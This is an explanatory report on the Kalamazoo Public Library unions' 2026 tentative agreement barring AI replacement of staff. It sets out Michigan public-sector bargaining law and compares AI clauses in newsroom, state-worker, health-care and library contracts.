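# The Kalamazoo Public Library unions' tentative agreement on AI protections

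## The library, its three unions and the rules of public-sector bargaining in Michigan

Three unions represent staff at the Kalamazoo Public Library, a library system in southwest Michigan. In August 2026 Qynce Chumley, the treasurer of one of the unions, said they had reached a tentative agreement with the library on issues such as working conditions and performance reviews. Chumley said the agreement also prevents the library from replacing members of any of the three unions with artificial intelligence. Pay and benefits were still in dispute, according to *KPL unions reach an agreement on AI protections, as pay negotiations continue*, a story by the local public radio station, WMUK. On October 1, *Three KPL unions say they'll file an Unfair Labor Practice complaint* (Symonds, 2026) reported that the unions planned to file an unfair labor practice complaint, which accuses an employer of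 breaking labor law.

The value of the AI promise depends largely on matters outside AI, such as who employs the staff and what legal force a term has in Michigan when negotiators have accepted it but no vote has been held.

### The library and its money

The library has a central building and four branches: Alma Powell, Eastwood, Oshtemo and Washington Square. Alma Powell serves the city's northside. In July 2025 it was in temporary quarters while the library planned a permanent building, according to a job notice from Terry New, the head of human resources (New (2025), in *Branch manager*).

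Seven elected trustees govern the system, and a director, Michael Cockrell, runs it from day to day. The board has the employer's final vote on any union contract. Kalamazoo Public Library's *Board of Trustees & Administration* lists four terms that run to December 2028 and three, including that of the board's president, Dorla Bonner, that end in December 2026. Some new trustees could therefore be voting on a contract that reaches the board after that. The trustees usually meet on the fourth Monday of the month, according to Kalamazoo Public Library's *Meeting Schedule*, and members of the public may speak for three minutes each.

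Property tax makes up about 91 percent of the operating revenue that the library budgeted for the fiscal year starting in July 2026, according to Kalamazoo Public Library's *Public Meeting Agenda* (2026). The rate is 3.8565 mills, or about $3.86 per $1,000 of taxable value, so the owner of a house with a taxable value of $100,000 pays the library about $386 a year. The authorized maximum is 4.0 mills, but a state limit known as the Headlee rollback lowers the permitted rate when property values outgrow inflation, and the library already levies the most it can. The trustees therefore cannot increase the tax rate on their own to fund a raise. The money has to come from growth in property values, savings or another line of the budget.

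### Who belongs to which union

WMUK's *A KPL union asks residents to support its campaign for higher wages* describes the Union of KPL Aides and Hourly Custodians (the aides' union) as representing the library's part-time workers. Aides serve patrons, handle the circulation of books and help prepare programs. The Kalamazoo Public Library (2025) advertised an aide position of 24 to 27 hours a week and listed it under the aides' union. Kalamazoo Public Library's *Hourly Custodian* lists the part-time cleaning staff under the same union.

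The Kalamazoo Professional Librarians' Association represents the librarians. The third union covers library assistants and other support staff, but WMUK does not give its formal name. It is probably abbreviated "KPLSP", because the library uses those letters for two support jobs outside the aides' union. In May 2026 the trustees reclassified a "KPLSP" audio-visual library assistant position, and the letters also head Kalamazoo Public Library's *Custodian*, an advertisement for a day-shift job. Neither document explains the letters, so they could also be an internal job class.

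Chumley said the aides' union cared about protecting other people's jobs from AI because the librarians and library assistants supervise the aides. Likewise, the day-shift custodian trains the hourly custodians and checks their work.

"Supervisor" has a narrower meaning in labor law than in everyday library work. Michigan lets supervisors in public employment unionize, but generally keeps them out of the bargaining unit (the group of employees that a union represents together) of the people they supervise. In 2013 the Michigan Employment Relations Commission, the state agency that administers public-sector labor law, ruled on a disputed ballot in a union election at another Michigan library, the Faust Public Library. Its *Decision and Order Regarding Election* (2013) found that the voter, the head of children's services, was not a supervisor under the statute. According to the law firm Warner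 Norcross + Judd's *MERC erred in refusing to permit employer to pursue an alternative claim* (2015), the state Court of Appeals upheld the finding in 2015, so the ballot would count, but also let the library pursue an alternative claim. If the head of a department can fall outside the definition, a Kalamazoo librarian who directs an aide's shift may well do so too, so the division into three unions doesn't prove that there are three legal ranks.

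### The aides' first contract

The aides had recently organized when they posted an online petition, UKPLA's *KPL Aides Fight for $15/hr*, on March 1, 2022. They called themselves the largest group of employees at the library and said they were negotiating their first contract. The library had offered them $12 an hour, rising to $12.74 for the 2024/25 fiscal year, an increase of about 6 percent. The union asked for $15. It said that some members already earned more than the offer, had gone more than a year without a raise, and would have waited until at least 2025 for the next one.

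This is one side's account of an offer still under negotiation, written to win public support, and it does not cover how the talks ended. Job advertisements show part of the outcome. In an undated one, the Kalamazoo Public Library offered hourly custodians in the aides' union $14.40, or $13.10 during probation. By October 2025 the rate for an aide was $15.30. Pay rose well above the $12.74 criticized in the petition and eventually above the $15 demanded there, though more than three years later and after considerable inflation. The advertisements do not show whether most of that increase came from the first contract or a later adjustment.

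The petition also omits how the union won recognition. Michigan has two routes. An employer may recognize a union voluntarily once a majority of the workers have shown support, for instance by signing cards. Otherwise, the union can petition the state commission. Under Michigan Legislature's *Collective bargaining representative; petition; investigation; notice; hearing; election by secret ballot* (2025), the commission must order a secret-ballot election and certify the result if it finds after a hearing that there is a real question about representation. The two sides can waive the hearing and agree to hold the election.

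Workers at the East Lansing Public Library asked for voluntary recognition in July 2020, then voted overwhelmingly for a union, which the commission certified in September. Contract talks began that November, according to East Lansing Info's *East Lansing Public Library Workers Reject Contract, Continue Call for Better Conditions*. The workers did not sign a contract until late 2021, as East Lansing Info reported in *Library Workers Sign Contract, as Building Repair Costs Hit $1.4 Million* (2021).

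### What the law obliges the two sides to discuss

The federal law on private-sector unions excludes state and local government, so each state makes its own rules. Michigan's are in the Public Employment Relations Act, which began in 1947 as a law against strikes and was amended in 1965 to add the right to bargain. The act covers libraries. The commission treated the Faust library as a public employer, and in 2018 it ruled that the Macdonald Library in New Baltimore was a separate employer from the city because the library controlled its workers' wages and conditions (State of Michigan, 2018). The Kalamazoo library has its own board and budget, so it also looks like a clear case of a separate employer.

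Above all, the Act requires the employer and union to meet at reasonable times and confer in good faith over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. Good faith means sincerely trying to reach an agreement. Neither side has to make a concession, so an employer can lawfully refuse a particular raise indefinitely, provided that it is really negotiating.

Labor lawyers sort bargaining subjects by how strongly the duty to bargain applies. Wages and hours are mandatory subjects, so if one side raises them, the other must bargain. The parties may discuss permissive subjects if both are willing, but neither may press them to the point of deadlock. A few subjects are prohibited, and a contract term on one of them is unenforceable even if both sides wanted it. AI does not clearly belong to any one category. An employer's choice of catalog software, taken alone, looks like a management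 decision, but whether that software eliminates a library assistant's job is much closer to a condition of employment. A union therefore has a stronger claim that the employer must bargain if it frames its demand around jobs. The question may never need deciding in Kalamazoo because, according to Chumley, the library did bargain over the issue and agreed.

The Act's list of prohibited bargaining subjects for "public school employers" could be an obstacle to a no-replacement clause (a contract term that forbids the employer to replace covered workers with AI). An entry added by the 1994 amendments covers decisions about using technology to deliver educational programs and services, the staffing of that technology, and the effect of those decisions on employees. If that entry applied to the library, the clause could be challenged on the ground that the parties had no power to agree to it.

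The worry has some basis, because some Michigan libraries grew up inside school districts. Ann Arbor's library was under the public schools until Proposal A, a change in school finance, forced the two to separate in 1996. Its clerical staff had belonged to the schools' clerical union and had to organize again. They got their first contract with the library in 2002, according to the Ann Arbor District Library (2002).

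Still, the limits very probably do not apply to the Kalamazoo library. The Act defines a public school employer by reference to the boards of school districts, intermediate school districts and public school academies (Michigan's charter schools), and a library with its own elected board and its own tax levy is none of these. The section on strikes also treats school employers separately. In the copy of the Act hosted by the police union POAM (2008), the ban on strikes covers every public employee, but the ban on lockouts, in which an employer shuts its workers out, covers only public school employers. This is an inference from the Act's wording and from rulings about other libraries. A ruling on the Kalamazoo library itself would be better evidence, and the legislature has revised the list of prohibited subjects since 1994.

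### From a tentative agreement to a contract

A union contract is a set of articles on subjects such as schedules, discipline and pay. Negotiators usually work through the articles one at a time, and the text they sign off on for each is called a tentative agreement. They tend to leave money until last because it is the hardest part and because each side wants to know what else it has won before settling it. The Kalamazoo negotiators followed this order, agreeing on working conditions and performance reviews while pay was still open.

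A side that backs out of a tentatively agreed article without good reason risks being accused of bargaining in bad faith, so most such articles survive into the final contract. But an employee cannot enforce the article against the employer until the whole contract takes effect.

Ratification comes next, normally through a vote by the union's members and then one by the employer's governing board. WKZO, a Kalamazoo radio station, reported a typical case at Western Michigan University, where 300 custodians, dining staff, tradespeople and others ratified a tentative two-year contract on a Monday, to run from August 2025. The university's trustees then called a special meeting to consider it. Either vote can fail. The East Lansing library workers turned down a contract because it gave contingent staff no grievance process and no protection against dismissal without "just cause", and because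 it lacked a 2 percent annual raise to match the one promised to the library's director. If the three Kalamazoo unions keep separate contracts, each would presumably hold its own vote, and one could reject terms that the others had approved.

The grievance process that the East Lansing workers held out for is the usual way to enforce a contract. An employee or the union files a written complaint naming the article the employer has broken. The complaint goes to a manager, and then up the hierarchy if the manager rejects it. Many contracts let the union take an unresolved grievance to an arbitrator, a neutral outsider whose decision binds both sides. The arbitrator's job is to apply the contract as written, without adding protections that the negotiators left out, so the wording of a clause is decisive. A library assistant who lost a post after the library bought an AI system would have to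 show that this was a "replacement" as the article uses the word. An unfair labor practice complaint goes instead to the state commission, because it alleges a breach of the Act.

### When the talks fail

In much of the private sector, workers who cannot get a contract may strike. Section 2 of the Michigan Act bars public employees from striking, and employers may discipline or dismiss those who do.

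The law instead provides a slower process. The commission can send a mediator, who has no power to impose terms. If mediation fails, either side can ask for fact finding, in which a neutral appointee hears both cases and recommends a settlement that neither side has to accept. Binding arbitration over the terms of a new contract is available to police and firefighters but not to library workers. An employer that has bargained in good faith to a real deadlock may put its last offer into effect.

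The Michigan Employment Relations Commission's *Fact Finder's Report* on The Library Network, a cooperative of Michigan libraries, shows how long public-sector bargaining can take. The contract expired on September 30, 2010. The two sides revised several terms but could not reach a full agreement, even with a mediator. The employer petitioned for fact finding in June 2011, the commission appointed a fact finder in August, and the hearing opened on October 24, more than a year after the contract expired.

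Such delay usually hurts the employer less than the staff, who keep working without the raise they want. Public pressure is one of the few ways they have left to press their case, and the aides have used it twice, with the 2022 petition and a 2026 request that residents attend a trustees' meeting. In November 2026 the city's teachers, who are also barred from striking, were in their third school year under their last contract and had been through two mediation sessions, with another due the following week (Arney, 2026, *Kalamazoo Public Schools, teachers union still at odds on new contract*).

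## 2023 to mid-2026: how unions came to bargain over AI, and what the clauses do

Union contract terms on AI were about three years old when the Kalamazoo negotiators took up the subject in 2026. The first to attract wide attention came from Hollywood, where the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck the major studios for almost five months in 2023. Its members then voted 99 percent in favor of a contract that raised pay and set guidelines on AI, Michigan Public (2023) reported. Under the guidelines, studios could still use AI, but they could not make a writer use it, and a writer could not lose a credit because of AI-generated text.

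The Guild's next contract, which runs to May 2030, keeps all of those terms, according to Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*. It also requires a studio to tell the Guild if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and the Guild may then ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers. Members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, as Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026) records. That is about 90 percent, down from 99 percent for the previous contract, but the new contract also raised members' health costs, so the drop is poor evidence of how they felt about the AI terms.

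OECD Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining* reproduces the writers' clause as an example. It also includes advice from PSI, a global federation of public-service unions, to pair such clauses with others on consultation and data rights. Most of the AI contract wording that American unions have published comes from newsrooms. It does not always suit library aides, because much of their work is physical or face to face, while newsrooms sell text, which AI can produce directly.

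### Bans on layoffs and replacement

The most direct type of AI clause forbids an outcome, such as layoffs. More than two dozen contracts negotiated by the NewsGuild, a large union of American journalists, had some AI language when it published *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. The magazine The New Republic accepted one of the strictest versions. Its staff may use generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content) as "a complementary tool in editorial work" but not as "a primary tool for creation". AI may not lead to layoffs, fill vacant posts or reduce the pay of the workers the union represents.

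The wording about vacant posts matters because an employer that wants fewer staff seldom has to dismiss anyone. It can wait for people to leave and not replace them, and a clause that mentions only layoffs doesn't prevent this attrition. Journalists at TIME, who ratified a contract in May 2026, won "No layoffs due to AI" and 14 days' notice of new AI technology, according to NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY represented journalists at TIME win new contract*. On those words alone, TIME could leave a departing reporter's job unfilled and give the work to software. The New Republic's contract prevents this by barring management from replacing a vacant union position with AI, according to NewsGuild's *New Republic Union secures three-year deal with $21k increase in salary floor*.

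Even the stricter version has a gap. An editor might leave and the magazine might never advertise the job, because AI has made the remaining editors fast enough to absorb the work. The union would argue that AI had "filled" the vacancy, and management would answer that people are doing the work and the budget no longer covers the post. An arbitrator would have to choose between the two readings.

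The main difficulty with every ban of this kind is proving the cause. The union normally carries the burden of proof in a dispute over what a contract means, and employers rarely say they are dismissing someone because of AI. They cite falling revenue or a reorganization, often truthfully. The union would have to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as a tool bought shortly before the layoffs, its use for the laid-off workers' tasks, or a budget memo listing the savings.

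The contract at New York Magazine prohibits layoffs due "solely" to AI and gives four extra weeks of severance to staff laid off partly because of it, according to MediaPost's *'New York Magazine' Signs Contract Deal, Prevents A Walkout*. Few layoffs have only one cause, so the ban will rarely apply, and the severance term will probably apply more often.

### Notice and bargaining over effects

A second approach sets procedures the employer must follow when adopting AI but leaves the outcome open. Staff at CBS News 24/7, the network's streaming service, ratified such a contract in April 2026. The company must give "advance notice" before it implements new generative AI systems and must meet the union twice a year to discuss them, according to Writers Guild of America East's *WGA East Members at CBS News 24/7 Ratify Third Union Contract* (2026). It must also bargain over AI's impact, and staff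 may take their names off AI-produced work, as TheWrap's *CBS News 24/7 Union Ratifies Contract With AI Guardrails* reported. The 60 members had staged a one-day walkout earlier in the year over raises, schedules and severance.

This forbids an employer from introducing the tool without notice. An employer that has given notice and bargained in good faith can usually go ahead without the union's agreement. The advantage for the union is that a violation is easier to prove, because it needs only the date the tool went into use and the date, if any, the company gave notice. It does not have to establish why a person lost a job.

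A dispute at the political news company Politico shows how such a clause works in practice. Its journalists' first contract, ratified in 2024, requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

The union objected to two products. "Live Summaries" posted AI-written accounts of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate near the top of the homepage. The "Report-Builder", made with the firm Capitol AI, generated 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers, with headlines and citations to the journalists' articles. The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, and the arbitrator ruled for it on November 26, 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win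 landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that the company had not given the union the notice or the chance to bargain that the contract required. No human editor had checked either product. The summaries contained uncorrected factual errors, and the reports contained "glaring errors" that would not have met newsroom standards. The arbitrator wrote that AI "as used in these instances" "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

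The case did not depend on that last remark, though it got the most attention. Launching even a flawless tool without notice would have broken the notice term. The errors mattered to the separate question of oversight, where the union had unusually good evidence because the output was public and anyone could compare it with the company's stylebook. An AI system that sorts library requests out of public view would leave much less evidence.

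*Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) prints in full the statement in which Politico's chief executive and editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision and would follow it. They also wrote that "we must adapt quickly". After months of further negotiation, the company agreed to shut down the Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The details of the ruling and the remedy come from the union's press releases, though management's statement confirms that the company lost.

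The union won completely, but the ruling came fifteen months after the first grievances. The clause also did not set the number of journalists. The union reported over 270 members in its first press release and over 225 in the later one. It did not explain the difference, which may have nothing to do with AI, but a duty to give notice of new tools would not have prevented it.

A union with no AI clause may still be able to challenge an employer's use of AI under older contract terms. Several unions at the newspaper chain McClatchy have filed grievances over a "content scaling agent", a tool that runs on Anthropic's Claude model and repackages reporters' stories for particular audiences. They cite terms that require advance notice of major technological changes, as CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) describes.

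McClatchy also allows a rough comparison, because it uses the same tool at union and non-union papers. At the Sacramento Bee, whose union ratified AI provisions in February 2026, reporters withhold their names from stories produced with the tool, and the byline names an editor or "staff" instead. At the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which has no union, such stories carry the reporter's name and a note that AI assisted. A McClatchy executive said the company would use reporters' names wherever a contract did not prevent it. The contract wording therefore changed how the company labeled the stories, without an arbitrator's ruling, but both papers use the tool.

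### Higher severance

Some contracts give workers more severance if AI replaces them. In April 2025, according to Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Members at CBS News Ratify New Union Contract* (2025), more than 270 writers, producers, editors and graphic artists at CBS News ratified one. Anyone who loses a job because of AI receives 50 percent more severance than someone who loses a job for another reason, according to TheWrap's *CBS News to Give Employees Larger Severance if They’re Replaced by AI*. The company also promised to indemnify staff against legal trouble caused by generative AI if it assigned them to use the software and they followed its policies. The CBS News 24/7 contract has the same severance increase.

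The clause does not stop the company from replacing anyone. The extra severance is a modest deterrent and is worth more as help for the employee who leaves. An employee entitled to 20 weeks' severance would get 30, and the company would recover the extra ten weeks' pay after ten weeks of not paying the salary, leaving aside the cost of the software.

It also gives the employer a reason to attribute the layoff to something other than AI. The union has to prove the cause, as it does under a ban, but a full arbitration over ten weeks' pay per person may not be worth the expense unless many people lose their jobs at once. Other NewsGuild contracts that permit AI to eliminate work provide for transfers to other roles, with training, and reserve the enhanced severance for those who do not stay.

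### Human review and joint committees

Pennsylvania's agreement with its state workers is the best-known example in American government. In January 2024 the state began a trial of ChatGPT with 175 employees. Local 668 of the Service Employees International Union represents about 10,000 of the state's workers. Its president, Steve Catanese, feared for their jobs and asked for talks.

Two documents followed in March 2025. Governor Josh Shapiro published a letter of commitments to all state employees, in which he described the aim as higher productivity, "not with the agenda of substituting Commonwealth employees with AI". Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil-society groups, explains in *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed to AI protections* that the administration and the union also signed a side letter, a binding supplement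 to the main contract. The union can hold the state to the side letter, whereas a governor can withdraw a public letter and a successor can ignore it.

The agreement's central term requires a "human in the loop", meaning that workers "oversee, review, and guide generative AI tool outputs", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* (2026). The agreement also defines a public employee as a person and generative AI as a tool, and it has no end date, according to Miller and Conti-Cook's *SEIU Local 688 won strong protections for workers and the public* (2025). They advised the union during the talks and describe a worker board that will "oversee" the introduction of AI. The board has a milder official name, the Generative AI Labor and Management Collaboration Group. It includes union-represented employees and managers from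 the Department of Human Services, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania.

The human-review term bars the state from letting AI act alone. A breach would be fairly easy to show if someone found a benefits letter or a decision that no employee had checked. But the term does not set a minimum number of employees. Participants in the trial reported that ChatGPT saved them an average of 95 minutes a day, about a fifth of a working day. If anything like that held across an office, four people could do the work of five while still reviewing everything the software produced. The state maintains that AI has eliminated no jobs, and most uses so far are basic, such as reading handwritten clemency applications and sorting customer requests.

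Review can also become a formality. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, asked whether the reviewers have enough training to spot subtle errors. Catanese, the union president, told the Inquirer that the protections were not "fully guaranteed forever", but that almost no other public servants in the country had them.

The health system Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its workers, went further toward joint management in 2025. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) is based on direct observation of the talks. The three observers were sympathetic, since Kochan had presented a framework for worker involvement to both sides before bargaining began. About 300 union leaders and 80 managers met in February 2025 to compare expectations. A joint subgroup then spent more than 150 hours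 on AI, starting from each side's underlying interests instead of the usual exchange of demands.

The agreement has two main parts. A national task force of five union and five management members receives information about planned AI projects and makes recommendations. More than 3,500 existing teams of frontline workers and managers are trained to propose their own uses of AI. A preamble commits both sides to technology that will "complement clinical judgment and professional practice".

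The hardest argument was over when the unions would become involved. They wanted to take part from the moment someone defines a problem that AI might solve. Management doubted this was feasible because some plans are confidential and many units at Kaiser choose technology. The agreement left it to the task force to work out a process for early involvement.

It is hard to say what this forbids. Kaiser would break the agreement if it refused to convene the task force or withheld the information it had promised, and minutes and correspondence would show that. If it listened to a recommendation and rejected it, the union would have little to enforce. The arrangement depends on trust, and Kaiser and its unions have had a formal partnership for 29 years, which few employers can match.

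A committee with less contractual backing may not prevent disputes. Technology workers at the New York Times struck for eight days and won a contract with a committee "to discuss the potential impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence". In May 2026 their union filed two grievances and an unfair labor practice charge. Flood (2026) reported for Fox News that the union accused the Times of using AI to monitor workers' performance and of failing to notify the union.

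### Librarians, nurses and library support staff

Three settlements are closer to Kalamazoo's in location or type of work. The first covered librarians, archivists and curators at the University of Michigan, whose union announced a tentative agreement on an AI article on April 16, 2025 (LEO-GLAM, 2025). Pay was the last issue still open, according to Longoria's *Library and museum employee union makes progress in their contract bargaining*. The parties signed the whole contract a month later. It was the first contract for any union at the university to include AI language, according to AFT Michigan, the librarians' state federation.

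The contract, published by the University of Michigan (2025), lets employees use their professional judgment to decide "the appropriate use of AI" to assist them in their work. The university may not use AI to reproduce an employee's voice or likeness without written consent. Three representatives from each side may meet for one hour each academic term to discuss the use of AI to replace or automate professional judgment.

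A librarian ordered to use a chatbot against professional judgment would have a plausible grievance, although the word "appropriate" gives the university room to argue. A synthetic recording made without consent would be a clearer breach. The memorandum makes replacement only a subject for the hour's discussion, and it states that nothing in the memorandum "obligates the Parties to negotiate". If the university cut a cataloging post after buying an AI system, the librarian would have to rely on the contract's ordinary layoff article. The memorandum expires with the contract unless both sides extend it.

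A memorandum can avoid that weakness. *Examples of Memoranda of Understanding* (2026), a collection by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), includes one from another campus that also relies on labor-management meetings but allows the union to take violations through grievance and arbitration.

Nurses at Munson Medical Center in Traverse City, in northern Michigan, ratified a three-year contract in June 2026, after working without one since March 10. They held a town hall, gathered thousands of signatures and staged a practice strike before settling after a 20-hour session, according to the Michigan Nurses Association's *Traverse City RNs Reach Tentative Contract Agreement with Munson*. *As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital* (Keenan-Kurgan, 2026) reported that AI was one of the big issues throughout the talks. Munson is a private nonprofit, so its staff can lawfully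 strike, unlike Michigan library workers.

The Munson nurses' contract defines AI, protects nurses' voice in patient care, and requires the hospital to notify the union of new AI technology and give nurses a chance to meet about it, according to Interlochen Public Radio's *Munson nurses ratify new 3-year deal, after months without a contract* (2026). Megan Slater, a nurse on the bargaining team, said the union had not won language to "absolutely flat out deny any AI being used", but could press for education and question whether a tool was appropriate. The hospital's spokesperson, Megan Brown, similarly called the result a "seat at the table" and said that AI was not meant to "fully replace clinical judgment".

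Both sides describe the clause as requiring notice and a discussion, so that description is probably right. The union could show a breach if a tool appeared on a ward unannounced. But these terms would not let the union stop the hospital from going ahead after the meeting or from employing fewer nurses as a result.

The third settlement is closest to the Kalamazoo case because it covers support staff at a public library and deals with their jobs. On May 7, 2026, negotiators for the Tompkins County Public Library in Ithaca, New York, and its Support Staff Association, part of the United Auto Workers, agreed on AI language. The library may adopt AI and automation only in a way that "does not unduly affect staff members' employment, wages, or benefits", according to the union's bulletin to members, *SSA Contract Negotiations Update* (Stratton, 2026). The parties took their definition of AI from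 the Oxford English Dictionary and agreed to refer to AI guidance that the American Library Association was then drafting.

The dictionary was a practical choice because negotiators can argue for days over a definition. A narrow one, such as one limited to generative AI, would also let an employer argue that it doesn't cover a scheduling or sorting system. The Oxford entry broadly covers machines that exhibit or simulate intelligent behavior. Because the clause also mentions automation, it might cover self-checkout kiosks and book-sorting machines, whether or not anyone would call them intelligent. But the dictionary's editors revise entries, so it would be safer for a contract to quote the definition or give the date of the version it means.

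The weak point is the word "unduly", which implies that some effect on employment is acceptable, and the bulletin doesn't specify how much. Laying off half the support staff would surely count as undue, but it is unclear whether leaving a vacancy open or cutting a part-time worker's week from 25 hours to 20 would. The union would have to prove to an arbitrator both that AI or automation caused the loss and that the loss was undue.

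The procedural terms would be easier to enforce. The library must give notice before it introduces AI, pay for training if job functions change, and review its AI applications with the union every year. AI may not be the "sole basis" for discipline, dismissal or a performance evaluation, though a manager could satisfy that rule by adding one reason of their own. The annual review could help with the harder question of cause, because it would create a record of which tools the library used and which tasks they took over.

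The support staff approved the contract unanimously, nearly 18 months after the previous one expired, according to *Tompkins Library workers secure contract after lengthy talks*. The library's board expected to vote on June 23. The contract runs only to the end of 2027, so the staff will be bargaining over AI again fairly soon.

### Whether AI belongs in a contract

Many employers would rather keep AI out of contracts. They mainly argue that a contract lasts for years while the technology changes in months. Tyson Evans, the chief product and brand officer of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, told CJR in April 2026 that "we just don't see the contract as a useful vehicle" for explicit guarantees, because it was too soon to know how the tools would develop. ProPublica's union had just held a one-day strike partly over AI. A New York Times spokesperson said the paper favored safeguards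 while "leaving flexibility to iterate as the technology evolves".

This argument has some merit. A rule about a particular tool can become obsolete before the contract expires, and a long notice period can delay harmless changes as well as harmful ones. Kaiser's managers made a similar argument about speed, linking it to serving patients as well as to competition. The public has an interest too. Mark Fagan, who teaches at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, told the Inquirer that AI offers "endless opportunities" for better and fairer public services, but added that governments should first find a problem and then ask whether AI is the best solution.

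The unions want AI rules in their contracts because an employer can rewrite a policy whenever it likes, whereas a contract term binds it until the contract ends and gives workers somewhere to take a complaint. The Times's editorial principles already prohibit generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review, yet management struck out or altered a union proposal that would have put human oversight in the contract. The two sides largely agreed on good practice but disagreed over whether the company should be able to revise the rules alone. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, said that if contracts across the industry settle on giving workers no say over AI, that will quickly become the standard.

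Uncertainty about AI is a weaker argument against a ban on replacement than against rules for particular tools. A clause such as "AI shall not result in layoffs" does not go out of date when a new model appears, but keeping people on costs the employer more as AI becomes able to do more of their work. The clause is therefore an agreement about who bears the risk that AI turns out to be very capable. An employer may reasonably decline that risk or ask for something in return, such as lower raises, but without a clause the staff bear it.

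A government short of money may also be tempted to spend less on people and more on software, Sharma told the Inquirer, and politicians dislike admitting that an AI project has failed. But promising to keep jobs that an agency no longer needs would cost taxpayers money that could buy other services. Transfers and retraining partly address both concerns, because they protect workers without preserving every task, provided that the employer has other work to offer.

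Labor leaders may need outside help to design adequate long-term safeguards against displacement, according to Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers*, which examines agreements in Ireland, Italy and Pennsylvania. The unions Partnership on AI interviewed had already turned to academics and allied unions for help.

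## Spring 2026: joint bargaining and the library's draft AI policy

The three unions at the Kalamazoo library bargained together for the first time in 2026, according to WMUK. Talks had begun by May 18, when the head of human resources updated the trustees on them, and were still going on October 1, Symonds reported. WMUK described the aides' union as negotiating "alongside" the other two, which could mean either a single team with one set of proposals or three teams that bargain at the same table and share information. It is also unclear from this wording whether the talks will produce one contract or three.

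### What joint bargaining changes

When unions bargain separately, the employer can settle first with the most willing one and then present that deal to the others as the going rate. Joint talks remove most of this advantage, because every union hears every offer. They also help unions that can't legally strike and depend on public support, since three unions can bring more people to a trustees' meeting than one.

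The drawback of joint bargaining is that the unions have to settle their own differences. The librarians want paid parental leave, for example, while the aides want a higher hourly rate, and both would come out of the same budget. The library decides how to divide the money when it negotiates with each union separately, but in joint talks the unions have to agree on a division, or at least stop the library from exploiting their disagreement. A union that holds out can also delay a deal that the other two would accept.

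Joint bargaining means fewer meetings for the library and, on subjects such as performance reviews, possibly one text for its managers to apply instead of three. It may also prevent each union from waiting to see what the last one won and then asking for a little more. But the library can no longer settle with one union and isolate the rest, and a dispute with one can easily spread to all three.

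An employer can usually refuse to bargain jointly with several unions. Under federal labor law, which Michigan's commission often consults when interpreting the state Act, neither side can insist on merging the negotiations of separate bargaining units. But each union may choose its own negotiators, including people from other unions. The library therefore probably agreed to joint bargaining, or at least chose not to oppose it.

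Joint talks also made it easier to bargain over AI. The aides' union was most worried about the jobs of librarians and library assistants. But a union has the right to bargain only for the workers it represents, so the library could have declined to discuss librarians' jobs with the aides. With all three unions taking part, each could bargain for its own members, and a single contract term could cover everyone.

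### The May 18 meeting

Seven Kalamazoo Public Library trustees met on May 18, 2026, and began by removing an AI policy from the agenda and adding the reclassification of a library assistant's post. The minutes, which the library included in its packet for the June meeting, contain no reason for the removal and no description of the policy, which could have been new or a revision of an existing one. None of the committees that reported that evening mentioned working on it.

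Terry New, the head of human resources, told the trustees that labor negotiations "continue to progress well". New was speaking for the employer, and the minutes do not record which subjects New meant. The remark is consistent with the situation in August, when the two sides had agreed on working conditions but not on pay.

No member of the public spoke during either comment period. After 49 minutes on nearly all their other business, the trustees met in closed session about the negotiations from 6:19 to 7:28. Michigan's Open Meetings Act lets a public body discuss bargaining strategy in private, so the minutes do not show what instructions, if any, the trustees gave their negotiators.

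The minutes contain no evidence that the missing policy was connected to the closed session, although the unions announced an agreed term on AI three months later. Boards often postpone items for routine reasons. At the same meeting, a presentation on the summer reading program was removed from the agenda because the presenter could not attend. Signal Cleveland's *Staffer slams AI use at Cuyahoga County library* reports that the president of that Ohio library's board asked in June to postpone a vote on its AI policy until an executive could be there to explain it.

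The Kalamazoo agenda for June 22 does not list the AI policy. The closed session planned for that evening was for the director's evaluation, with no mention of labor talks. The Kalamazoo Public Library scheduled four more regular board meetings from July to October, and it is unclear whether the trustees took up the policy at any of them. The rules it would have set for staff and patrons are also unknown. (An AI policy approved in 2024 by the "KPL Board of Trustees" belongs to a different library, in Kenosha, Wisconsin.)

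### Where AI enters library work

Libraries have found several uses for AI. The *Staff AI Usage Policy* (2024) of Hastings Public Library, also in Michigan, lists idea generation, proofing, data analysis and marketing material. *AI Policy for Public Libraries* (Park, 2026) describes a survey of public library workers, run by a group that is writing a model policy. That policy will cover the choice of materials, reference questions, the tools patrons use to search, and other services.

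Librarians answer most reference questions, in which patrons ask for help finding information. A chatbot can draft an answer in seconds, but the answer may be wrong. Kenosha Public Library (2024) therefore requires employees to disclose AI-generated answers and cross-reference them, for instance by suggesting academic journals or government websites. Checking uses some of the time saved, but a librarian who still spends less time on each question can handle more of them.

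Software can propose subject headings and a summary for a new book, which a cataloger then corrects. This affects the work of librarians and library assistants. Outside suppliers may already do some of this work. The library's 2025–26 budget had about $70,000 for "cataloging and processing" under technical services, and at least part of that probably goes to suppliers. If a supplier used AI to offer more cataloging for the same price, the staff's share of the work could shrink even if no one at the library used AI.

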